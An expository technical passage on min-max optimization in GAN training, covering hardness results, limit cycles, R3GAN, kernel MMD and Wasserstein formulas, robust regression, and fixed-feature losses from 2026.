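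Farnia and Ozdaglar's own alternative gives the discriminator a limited right of reply. They replace the objective $V$ with

$$V^{\mathrm{prox}}(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\; V(G,\tilde D)-\lambda\|\tilde D-D\|^2,$$

and look for an equilibrium of this new game. A very large $\lambda$ holds the discriminator in place and gives back the original game, while $\lambda=0$ gives it a free reply. They proved that the best generator for a Wasserstein GAN is part of such an equilibrium. When they repeated the freezing test with this objective on the two Wasserstein methods, the loss and the pictures held up in three of four cases. In the fourth, WGAN-GP on faces, the loss still fell, but only a third as much as before.

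### How hard is it to find a stationary point?

Both notions are stronger than the one that complexity theorists usually study. At an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point, the slopes offer neither player an improvement of more than $\varepsilon$:

$$-\nabla_x f\cdot(x'-x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_y f\cdot(y'-y)\le\varepsilon$$

for all permitted moves $x'$ and $y'$. Every equilibrium and every local min-max point meets this condition, so an algorithm that can't find a stationary point can't find the others either. If each variable must stay between 0 and 1, a stationary point always exists. A gradient step followed by a return to the permitted range maps the range continuously into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem such a map leaves some point where it is.

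In ordinary minimisation, such points are easy to find. Away from the boundary, whenever the gradient is larger than $\varepsilon$, a suitable step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The loss can't fall below its minimum, so the number of steps is at most of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. This argument needs a potential, which is a quantity that improves at every step, and here the loss is one. In a min-max game, one player tries to lower the objective while the other tries to raise it, so the objective can't serve as a potential.

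In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis gave the first proof that this difference matters. They studied points where neither player can gain $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. When $\delta$ is large, such a point may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. A point always exists if $\delta$ is small enough, but finding it is PPAD-complete.

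A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as the standard problem of the class PPAD, which concerns a graph with $2^N$ nodes arranged in lines and loops that never branch. A program computes the neighbours of any node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. The line must have one, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is equally hard, and researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for either problem.

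The 2020 proof had a gap for anyone interested in GANs, because it relied on coupled constraints, where one player's permitted moves depend on the other's position. Its objective has the form

$$f(x,y)=F(x)\cdot(x-y),$$

and the constraints keep $x$ close to $y$. The gradient for $y$ is $-F(x)$. The gradient for $x$ is $F(x)$ plus a term proportional to $x-y$, which the constraint makes negligible. Both players therefore want to move in the direction $-F(x)$, and can stop only where $F$ is zero or the boundary blocks them. For suitable functions $F$, finding such a place is PPAD-hard.

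The weights of a generator and a discriminator are not linked in a similar way. Coupling can make even easy games hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that problems with bilinear objectives, such as $xy$, become PPAD-hard when their constraints are coupled.

### The 2026 results

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that each variable stays between 0 and 1. Weight clipping imposes the same kind of constraint by keeping each of a critic's weights within a fixed range.

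The construction encodes two hard problems at once. Groups of variables represent the wires of a logic circuit, and a wire carries a 1 if its $x$ and $y$ values are far apart and a 0 if they are close. If every wire carries the right value at a stationary point, that point gives a solution to the first problem, which is about the circuit. If a wire that should carry a 1 fails, its $x$ and $y$ values are close, which is the condition the 2020 proof had to impose. Those values then give a solution to the second problem, which is encoded in that wire.

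Three more results followed within the year. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* drops the assumption that PPAD-hard problems are difficult. It considers algorithms that, like gradient training, can only query the value and gradient of $f$ at chosen points. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in $d$ for some smooth objectives, even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially with $d$ and computation between queries is unlimited.

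In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even for quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms. The difficulty comes from restricting the variables to values between 0 and 1. Setting the gradient of a quadratic to zero gives a system of linear equations, but under this restriction each variable may be at 0, at 1 or in between. That gives $3^n$ patterns for $n$ variables, and the equations are linear only once the pattern is fixed. The result therefore has less bearing on networks whose weights have no bounds.

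*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each player has a single variable. The problem is then at least as hard as finding a stationary point of an ordinary loss to extremely high precision, and a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries. This rules out fast algorithms for very high precision, but moderate precision is easy because a grid search takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. The number of queries becomes exponential only as the number of variables grows.

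| Problem | Target | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave game | global solution | polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Minimisation of a nonconvex loss | stationary point | of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Game that is concave for the max player only | local solution | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Game with neither property | stationary point | exponential in $d$ in the worst case |

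### Attractors that are not solutions

The hardness results do not describe what an algorithm does when it fails. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that it can settle into a cycle that contains no stationary point at all. Their simplest example adds a small term to the familiar game:

$$f(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right).$$

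With very small steps, the players move according to $\dot x=-y$ and $\dot y=x+\varepsilon(y-y^3)$. Half the squared distance from the origin then changes at the rate $\varepsilon(y^2-y^4)$. Averaged over a circle of radius $r$, this rate is

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{r^2}{2}-\frac{3r^4}{8}\right),$$

which is positive for $r^2<4/3$ and negative beyond. Players who start near the origin spiral outwards and players who start far away spiral inwards, until both orbit at a distance of about 1.15.

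Extragradient solves $xy$ but can't escape this cycle. Its trial step changes the gradient by an amount proportional to the step size, so as the steps shrink, extragradient follows the same smooth motion as plain descent-ascent. On $xy$ that motion is a circle with no pull inward or outward, so even a tiny correction determines whether the method converges. In the modified game the motion has its own pull, which is stronger than the correction. Hsieh and colleagues proved that optimism, alternating updates and schemes with several discriminator steps per generator step have the same problem, provided that the step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. In their simulations, fixed step sizes gave similar results, and the popular optimiser Adam also failed.

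A second example has a stable stationary point near $(0.08,\,0.4)$, surrounded by two cycles. The inner cycle repels the players, so those who start outside it end up on the outer cycle and never reach the point. Hsieh and colleagues call the point a forsaken solution. It is not quite an equilibrium, because the objective curves upwards in $y$ there, so the max player could still gain by moving.

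These examples are polynomials in two variables, and Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in real GANs. The examples still weaken the case for choosing an algorithm by its performance on $xy$, because an exactly bilinear game is a borderline case, and an arbitrarily small change to it can reverse the ranking of the methods.

### R3GAN

If no algorithm can handle every objective, a designer can instead change the objective. Huang and colleagues took this approach with R3GAN, which combines the relativistic pairing loss with both gradient penalties. The discriminator solves

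$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[f\big(D(x)-D(G(z))\big)\big]-R_1-R_2,\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}),$$

and the generator pushes the same comparison the other way. As Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets the loss, the discriminator estimates the probability that a given real sample is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. The pairing is there to prevent missing modes, and the penalties are there to damp the rotation.

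Huang and colleagues first tested the loss with small networks on Stacked MNIST. Each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. A pretrained classifier identifies the digits in generated images so that the combinations can be counted. KL divergence then measures how evenly the generator produces them, with zero meaning a perfectly even spread.

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence |
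|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic pairing | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original GAN | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic pairing | R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Original GAN | R1 only | training diverged | – |

R3GAN's full-size networks also produced all 1,000 combinations and reduced the divergence to 0.029. For comparison, StyleGAN2 produced 940 and WGAN-GP 959.

### Why R1 alone fails far from equilibrium

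Training with R1 alone has been proven to converge locally, and Huang and colleagues extended that proof to the pairing loss. Yet both losses diverged early with R1 alone, and no penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 helped with the pairing loss. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples exploded.

The local proof assumes that the generated samples are already close to the real ones. In that case, R1's penalty on the discriminator's slope at real samples also reduces the slope at generated samples. Early in training the two sets are far apart, and R1 does not directly limit the slope at generated samples.

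Suppose the only real sample is at 0, the only generated sample is at 3, and the discriminator is $D(x)=-cx^2$. Its slope at the real sample is 0, so the R1 penalty is 0 for any $c$. The difference in scores is $9c$, so the discriminator's objective keeps improving as $c$ grows, and its slope at the generated sample, $-6c$, steepens without limit. R2 adds a penalty of $18\gamma c^2$, where $\gamma$ is the penalty weight, and $c$ then settles at a finite value.

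This problem is not visible in the Dirac-GAN, because R1 and R2 are identical there. The $x^2$ term that can hold the Dirac-GAN's generator in place near the data can grow unchecked far from the data.

Using both penalties also smooths the problem. R1 acts roughly like adding noise to the real samples, and R2 does the same for the generated ones. Huang and colleagues found that with both penalties, the average squared slope was about the same at real and generated samples even early in training.

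R1 alone can be enough. The StyleGAN series used it successfully, and Huang and colleagues reported stable training on faces when they stripped StyleGAN2 down to its basic network but kept R1. Whether R2 is essential therefore depends on the data and the networks.

### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

R3GAN's main result is on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces that StyleGAN2 also uses. At 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. To find the source of the improvement, Huang and colleagues changed StyleGAN2 step by step and trained each version on 5 million images. They first removed its special features, such as random noise inside the generator and a component that gives the discriminator a measure of how varied a batch is.

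| Version | FID after 5 million images |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| All special features removed | 12.46 |
| New loss added | 11.65 |
| Networks rebuilt from modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered FID by 0.81, and the new networks lowered it by another 4.6. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss made training stable enough to change the networks. That is plausible, but the sequence includes no run with the new networks and the old loss, so it doesn't establish how much the networks' gain depends on the new loss.

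The advantage over StyleGAN2 is only 6 per cent in this comparison but 27 per cent in the final scores. For the final run, Huang and colleagues tuned the settings and trained on 200 million images. The larger gap may come from longer training, tuning or both.

R3GAN also did well against diffusion models, which need many passes through a network to produce one image. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 in a single pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23 in 79 passes. Its recall was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models, so it covered slightly less of the data. Huang and colleagues did not test larger ImageNet images or text-to-image generation.

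The recipe is simpler than its predecessors but still needs tuning. The final penalty weight is 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for the larger FFHQ pictures, a 3,000-fold difference. In every experiment, the weight starts ten times higher and falls during an initial phase, while the learning rate or other settings also change. Some shortcuts that seemed harmless also broke training. StyleGAN2 saves time by applying its penalty once every several batches. When Huang and colleagues applied theirs once every eight batches, scores on photographs became slightly worse, but training on Stacked MNIST failed completely. A common 16-bit number format also severely impaired training until they replaced it with another.

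The R3GAN paper reports no error bars, because each experiment took days or weeks. Its results therefore show that R3GAN can reach good scores, but not how often training with a new seed would reach them.

### Tuning as a rival explanation

Earlier losses also had impressive scores, but many of those gains shrank under a fair comparison. Lucic and colleagues gave seven losses the same search over 100 settings and concluded that most reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. They found no loss that consistently beat the original GAN with the alternative generator cost. Jolicoeur-Martineau cited this result in 2018 while arguing that the original GAN lacked a comparison between real and generated samples, which Wasserstein critics already made.

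A method can appear better than another only because it was tuned more. Suppose FID follows a Gaussian distribution across random hyperparameter settings. The best of 10 settings is then on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 better. Researchers who try 100 settings for their own method and 10 for an older one will on average report a gain of about one standard deviation, even if the two methods are identical.

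This objection weakens R3GAN's FID results more than its Stacked MNIST results. Tuning could easily explain part of the gap between 2.75 and 3.78. A gap of 307 missing combinations is harder to explain that way, particularly since theory had predicted that the original loss would drop modes and the pairing loss would not. Measuring how large the difference usually is would still require repeated runs.

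### How the theorems and the recipe can both be right

The lower bounds show that every algorithm fails on some smooth objective, but not necessarily on the objectives that arise from photographs and convolutional networks. The functions in the proofs encode logic circuits and long hidden paths, and nobody has shown that GAN losses resemble them. Similarly, in ordinary training, finding even an approximate global minimum of a nonconvex loss is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely trains very large networks.

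The theorems are also about algorithms for a fixed objective, whereas Huang and colleagues kept a standard optimiser and adjusted the loss, the penalties and the networks until training worked. They measured success by image quality and variety. The experiments with frozen discriminators show that a generator can do well on both without being at an equilibrium.

Some theory explains why particular games are easier than the worst case. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives conditions under which alternating descent-ascent between two-layer networks converges to an equilibrium from a random start. The networks must be wide enough, and the game must have a hidden convex-concave structure, meaning it is convex-concave in the networks' outputs, though not in their weights. A GAN fits this description only partly, because the 2014 objective is concave in the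 discriminator's output but generally not convex in the positions of the generated samples.

Without such structure, a recipe's success on faces is little evidence that it will work on a new data set, and the training curve may not show that a run is failing. Restricting the adversary is a more reliable approach. If the objective is concave in the adversary's variables, the worst-case computation needed to find a local solution falls from exponential to polynomial. If the adversary's best response has a formula, substituting it into the objective leaves an ordinary minimisation problem.

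## When can the adversary's best response be written down exactly?

A Wasserstein critic maximises the gap between its average scores on real and generated samples, subject to a slope limit. With some other set of functions $\mathcal F$, the inner problem becomes

$$d(p,q)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\int f(x)\,\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Whether this maximum has a formula depends on $\mathcal F$. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) explains that $\mathcal F$ must be rich enough that the gap is zero only when $p=q$, but restricted enough that a reasonable number of samples gives a good estimate.

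### Linear critics compare means

Let the critic be $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le1$, and write $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ for the means of the real and generated data. The gap is $w\cdot(\mu_p-\mu_q)$, which is largest when $w$ points along the difference between the means:

$$w^*=\frac{\mu_p-\mu_q}{\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|},\qquad d(p,q)=\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|.$$

The generator then only has to minimise the distance between two averages, or the square of that distance, which is smooth at the solution. In the Dirac-GAN, where the discriminator is also linear, the squared distance is $\theta^2$. Each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8, so the generator approaches the data without circling.

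A linear critic is too weak for most purposes, since a generator that always outputs the average face gets a perfect score. In *Hidden Convexity of Wasserstein GANs*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2021) worked out what slightly richer critics compare, using two-layer networks with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the weights. If the hidden units square their input, the critic compares covariances. If they are rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero, it compares means within regions of the space.

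If the critic uses squaring units and the generator has a suitable penalty, the generator's best output has a closed form. It is the data matrix with each singular value $\sigma$ replaced by $\sqrt{\sigma^2-\beta}$, or by 0 if $\sigma^2<\beta$. With $\beta=9$, singular values of 5 and 2 become 4 and 0, so the generator drops the direction in which the data vary least. With a rectifier critic, you generally still have to solve a convex-concave game.

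### Kernel critics and the maximum mean discrepancy

A critic can be linear in features of the data instead of the data themselves. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of features, and let $f(x)=\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le1$. The same argument as before shows that the largest gap is the distance between the average features. Its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\big\|\mathbb E_p\phi(x)-\mathbb E_q\phi(y)\big\|^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y)+\mathbb E\,k(y,y'),$$

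where $x,x'$ are independent real samples, $y,y'$ are independent generated ones, and $k(x,y)=\langle\phi(x),\phi(y)\rangle$ is the kernel. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The right-hand side uses only the kernel, so the list of features can be infinitely long. In the language of the field, the critic ranges over the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

The best critic has a formula too. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function, and up to scaling it is

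$$f^*(t)=\mathbb E_p\,k(x,t)-\mathbb E_q\,k(y,t).$$

Suppose the real samples are $\{0,2\}$ and the generated ones are $\{1,1\}$. With the linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the discrepancy is zero because both means are 1. With $k(x,y)=(1+xy)^2$, the average over real pairs is $(1+1+1+25)/4=7$, the average over mixed pairs is $(1+9)/2=5$, and the average over generated pairs is 4. The squared discrepancy is therefore $7-2\cdot5+4=1$.

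This kernel corresponds to the features $(1,\sqrt2\,x,\,x^2)$. Their averages are $(1,\sqrt2,2)$ for the real samples and $(1,\sqrt2,1)$ for the generated ones, so only the last feature differs. The witness function is

$$f^*(t)=\frac{1+(1+2t)^2}{2}-(1+t)^2=t^2,$$

whose average is 2 on the real samples and 1 on the generated ones.

A polynomial kernel of degree two can't detect differences beyond the mean and variance. For example, it gives an MMD of zero between $\{-1,1\}$ and $\{-\sqrt2,0,0,\sqrt2\}$, which both have mean 0 and variance 1. With the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution of equal mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the witness function has one sign at the peak and in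 the tails, and the opposite sign in between, where the Gaussian is denser.

As a training loss, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel pulls each generated sample towards nearby real samples and pushes it away from other generated ones. The push makes the generator less likely to put everything on one mode. Both forces depend on the bandwidth $\sigma$. If two samples are 10 apart and $\sigma=1$, the kernel between them is $e^{-50}$, so the generator gets practically no gradient. With $\sigma=10$ the kernel value is 0.61, but a kernel this wide is insensitive to fine detail.

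### Exact optimal transport on a line

The Wasserstein distance generally has no formula, but for samples on a line, sorting gives the exact answer. Take two real points $a<b$ and two generated points $c<d$. Pairing $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$ costs $2(b-a)(d-c)$ more in squared distance than pairing them in order. Uncrossing pairs therefore never raises the cost, and the best plan matches the smallest real point to the smallest generated one, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on:

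$$W_2^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest real sample and $y_{(i)}$ the $i$-th smallest generated one. The subscript in $W_2$ marks the version of the distance that squares each movement. For $\{0,2\}$ and $\{1,1\}$ it gives $W_2^2=1$.

Sliced Wasserstein methods extend this to images and other high-dimensional data. They project both sets of samples onto a random direction, sort the projections, compute the distance, and average over many directions. Two distributions that agree along every direction are identical, but a computer can check only finitely many. Sorting also limits the method to comparing a generated batch with a real batch, not with the full data set, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*.

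### The formula for Gaussians

Write $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ for the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To turn $N(0,1)$ into $N(3,4)$ while keeping the points in order, send each $x$ to $3+2x$. Each point moves by $3+x$, so the average squared movement is $9+1=10$. In general,

$$W_2^2=(\mu-\mu')^2+(\sigma-\sigma')^2.$$

The same reasoning gives the formula for FID in higher dimensions, so FID is an exact transport cost when the image features are Gaussian. When they are not, FID does not measure any differences beyond means and covariances.

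The critic's best response also has a formula here. Feizi, Farnia and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding GANs*, studied data from a Gaussian with mean zero and a generator that multiplies Gaussian noise by a matrix. The best transport map between two such Gaussians is linear, so the discriminator needs only quadratic functions. In one dimension, if the data have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the output has standard deviation $s$, the game is

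$$\min_{s}\max_{A>0}\;\sigma^2(1-A)+s^2\Big(1-\frac1A\Big).$$

Setting the derivative in $A$ to zero gives $A=s/\sigma$. Substituting this back leaves $(\sigma-s)^2$, which the generator minimises by setting $s=\sigma$.

### A GAN that reduces to principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $r$ directions in which data vary most and discards the rest. Feizi and colleagues proved that a linear generator with $r$ random inputs, where $r$ is less than the dimension of the data, recovers exactly this solution if it minimises $W_2^2$.

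A linear generator with $r$ inputs can only produce points in an $r$-dimensional subspace. Any transport plan must move each data point at least as far as the nearest point in that subspace, so the squared distance is at least the variance of the data outside the subspace. The generator can reach this minimum because projected Gaussian data are still Gaussian, and a linear map of Gaussian noise can reproduce them. The best generator therefore uses the subspace that leaves the least variance outside, which is the one PCA finds. If the data have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, the best generator with one input produces variance 4 along the first axis, and the remaining squared distance is 1.

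Choosing a subspace is a non-convex problem, but an eigenvalue decomposition of the covariance matrix solves it exactly. Gradient descent-ascent does not solve it, at least in the formulation by Feizi and colleagues. There, the generator and discriminator must act on the same subspace, and gradient updates never move them out of the one they started in.

Feizi and colleagues also tested Wasserstein GANs on 100,000 samples from a 32-dimensional Gaussian. The generator and discriminator each had three hidden layers of 64 units. Some runs oscillated, and others settled at different bad solutions depending on the initial weights. After 20,000 passes through the data, the error in the covariance matrix was still well above zero in most cases. With a linear generator, WGAN-GP stopped oscillating but still settled at bad solutions. The GAN with a quadratic discriminator trained in less than a second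 on a laptop processor.

The comparison favours the quadratic discriminator because it suits Gaussian data, and a Gaussian can be fitted without a GAN. It still shows that general-purpose networks can fail on a problem with a known exact answer. Restricting the discriminator also reduces the data needed. With an unrestricted discriminator, the error in $W_2^2$ shrinks only as $n^{-2/d}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, even when the generator is linear with a single parameter, whereas with a quadratic discriminator it shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

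### Robust linear regression

An adversary can also alter the inputs of a model instead of scoring its outputs, which is the other sense of "adversarial training". Suppose a linear model predicts $y$ from $x$ as $w\cdot x$, and the adversary can add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ to each input. The model minimises the average over the training data of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2.$$

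The inner problem looks difficult because the adversary is maximising a squared error that is convex in $\delta$. If the model fits a point exactly, the gradient at $\delta=0$ is zero, so gradient ascent from there would not move.

But $\delta$ matters only through the single number $w\cdot\delta$, which can take any value between $-\varepsilon\|w\|$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The adversary should push the prediction as far as possible in the direction in which it is already wrong. For a residual $r=y-w\cdot x$, the best response is $\delta^*=-\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\varepsilon w/\|w\|$, or the same vector with either sign if $r=0$. The worst-case loss is

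$$\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2.$$

With $w=(3,4)$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a residual of 1, the adversary raises the squared error from 1 to $1.5^2=2.25$.

*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) proves that the formula also holds for other ways of measuring the size of $\delta$ if $\|w\|$ is replaced by the dual norm, which is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ when $\delta$ has size 1. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example, that sum is 7 and the loss is $1.7^2=2.89$.

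The worst-case loss is convex in $w$. Both $|y-w\cdot x|$ and $\|w\|$ are convex, so their weighted sum is too, and squaring preserves convexity because the sum is never negative. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives this proof and notes that standard convex-optimisation software can solve the problem directly. The min-max problem becomes an ordinary regression in which every local minimum is global.

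The result resembles ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to $\|w\|^2$ to the squared error, but the two can behave differently. With a single data point $x=1$, $y=1$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda w^2$ gives $w=1/(1+\lambda)$, so any positive penalty shrinks the weight. The robust loss, $(|1-w|+\varepsilon|w|)^2$, is smallest at $w=1$ when $\varepsilon<1$ and at $w=0$ when $\varepsilon>1$.

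The derivation requires the prediction to be linear in $\delta$. In a deep network, the effect of a perturbation depends on $x$ and on every layer, so this formula no longer gives the worst case.

### The generator's problem can stay hard

Robust regression and PCA are unusual because the outer minimisation is easy too. With a neural generator, that minimisation generally isn't easy, even if the critic is always optimal.

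With the earlier real samples $\{0,2\}$ and kernel $(1+xy)^2$, suppose the generator places two samples $y_1$ and $y_2$ directly. The squared discrepancy is zero at $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, but 1 at their midpoint $(1,1)$. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex. Starting from $(1,1)$, both samples receive the same gradient and move together to about 1.32, where they stop with a squared discrepancy of 0.27. This is a saddle point, because the slightest difference between the samples would let them separate. A network adds further non-convexity, because its weights affect many samples at once.

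An exact formula for the critic removes the circling and the lag between the two players, but the result can still depend on the random seed. As in an ordinary GAN, minimising the discrepancy to a finite training set also favours generators that copy that set.

### Moment-matching networks

Two groups independently trained neural generators with the MMD. Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015), in *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, described the MMD as playing the role of the discriminator and proved bounds on how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training set. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015) gave the method its usual name in *Generative Moment Matching Networks*. At each step they compared 1,000 real images with 1,000 generated ones, using a mixture of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths so they did not have to find one good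 bandwidth.

They also trained a version that generates codes instead of pixels. An autoencoder network first learns to compress images into short codes and reconstruct the images from them. The generator then learns to match the distribution of these codes, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the generated codes into images. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out images, estimated from generated samples. Higher values are better.

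| Model | MNIST digits | Toronto faces |
|---|---|---|
| GAN (2014) | 225 | 2,057 |
| Moment matching on pixels | 147 | 2,085 |
| Moment matching on codes | 282 | 2,204 |

Moment matching did much worse than the GAN on digits and about equally well on faces when applied to pixels, but it beat the GAN on both when applied to codes. Li, Swersky and Zemel say one reason is that the MMD needs more data for a reliable estimate in higher dimensions, and codes have fewer dimensions than images. However, both data sets are small and simple.

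On larger benchmarks, moment matching fell behind. Li, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *MMD GAN*, reported that its results on challenging data sets were not competitive with those of GANs, and that it needed rather large batches. They replaced the fixed Gaussian kernel with a learned one. An extra network $e$ maps images to features, and training adjusts it to make the discrepancy as large as possible:

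$$\min_G\max_e\;\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(e(x),\,e(G(z))\big).$$

The formula still solves part of the inner problem, since it gives the best critic for any fixed $e$. But $e$ is a neural network with no formula for its best response, so training is a min-max game again.

### Fixed features return in 2026

A decade later, researchers could use pretrained encoders, networks already trained to turn images into informative features. Freezing the encoder fixes the features, so the exact formulas apply and researchers don't need to train an adversary.

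*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gaussian transport formula as a training loss. Training batches had been too small for this. The features that FID uses have 2,048 dimensions, so a reliable covariance matrix needs far more than 2,048 images, but a typical batch has at most about 1,000. Yang and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from tens of thousands of recent outputs, but send gradients only through the current batch. Fine-tuning an existing one-pass image generator with this loss gave an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

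Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68. The generator got a lower, and therefore better, score because it matched the means and covariances of one encoder's features more closely than those photographs do. People can still tell its pictures from real ones. Yang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on newer encoders could improve the pictures while making FID worse.

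Feng and colleagues returned to the MMD and argued that the 2015 versions failed because they estimated the discrepancy poorly, not because the discrepancy itself was too weak. They summarise all 1.28 million training images once, using 4,096 representative points for each encoder, and compare that summary with 5,120 new images at every step. In a test on data from a spiral in 64 dimensions, this method traced the curve at every batch size. The Gaussian formula never did, because a mean and a covariance can't describe a spiral. The sliced Wasserstein loss missed parts of the spiral with the smallest batches.

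They then fine-tuned one image generator with six different losses, using a single encoder and 100 steps for most of them. The three MMD versions came closest to the real features, followed by the Gaussian formula, the sliced Wasserstein distance and drifting. Drifting, a related method from *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), also attracts generated samples to real ones and repels them from each other. *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026) notes that drifting rescales these forces, so it is not plain gradient descent on the MMD. This ranking from a short fine-tuning test may not hold for training from scratch, which is what drifting was designed for.

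A good kernel estimate does not make up for an incomplete encoder. When Feng and colleagues matched only the features of DINOv2, a strong modern encoder, the generated images scored within 1 per cent of real ones. Some pictures of lizards were hard to tell from photographs, but typewriters still had implausible keyboards. The full method therefore uses ten encoders and gives more weight to those on which the generator is furthest from real data. Its sliced Wasserstein score, averaged over 14 encoders, was 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the best earlier generator and 1 for real images.

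These weights act a little like an adversary, because they shift towards whatever the generator currently does worst. But there are only ten weights, and the features stay fixed. The evidence also concerns improving generators that already work, since Feng and colleagues started from a model that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned.

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made the features adversarial again. It first showed how a generator can exploit a fixed encoder. Adding one learned noise pattern to every image improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was clearly visible. During fine-tuning on the encoder behind FID, the distance in that encoder's features fell by 29.4 per cent between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the distance in the features of another encoder, CLIP, rose by 8.5 per cent.

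Their remedy keeps the fixed encoders and adds a trainable one, which maximises the same Gaussian distance that the generator minimises. Like a Wasserstein critic without a slope limit, the trainable encoder could increase this distance just by scaling up its output. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have approximately unit covariance, and they also limit the size of each encoder update. Compared with fixed features alone, the adversarial version reduced a distance averaged over six encoders by 38 per cent for one generator size and 32 per cent for another.

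## Can image generation be trained without an adversary?

The fixed-feature losses of 2026 mostly improve generators that can already produce images. Those generators usually learned to do so by regression, which needs a target output for every input. A collection of photographs doesn't specify which photograph is the target for each random input.

### Assigning inputs to images

Generative latent optimisation (GLO), a method from 2017, learns the assignment during training. Each training image $x_i$ gets its own input vector $z_i$, or code, and training adjusts the codes and the generator together to lower a reconstruction error such as

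$$\sum_i \|G(z_i)-x_i\|^2.$$

The loss sums one term per image, so the generator can't drop an image without raising the loss. But training doesn't make the codes follow a known distribution, so generating new images requires fitting one to them afterwards.

Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), from 2018, keeps the inputs random. For each training image, it finds the nearest generated sample and pulls that sample towards the image. Suppose there are two data points and two generated samples, both on the first point. The standard GAN loss traps them there, but moving either sample slightly towards the second point lowers the IMLE loss. However, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* notes that IMLE has no force that pushes generated samples apart. A sample that is not the nearest to any training image gets no gradient, however unrealistic it looks.

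### Regression on random pairs

Flow matching pairs images and noise at random. It draws a training image $x_1$, Gaussian noise $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them into $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. The network $u_\theta$ receives only the mixture and the time, and predicts the direction from the noise to the image:

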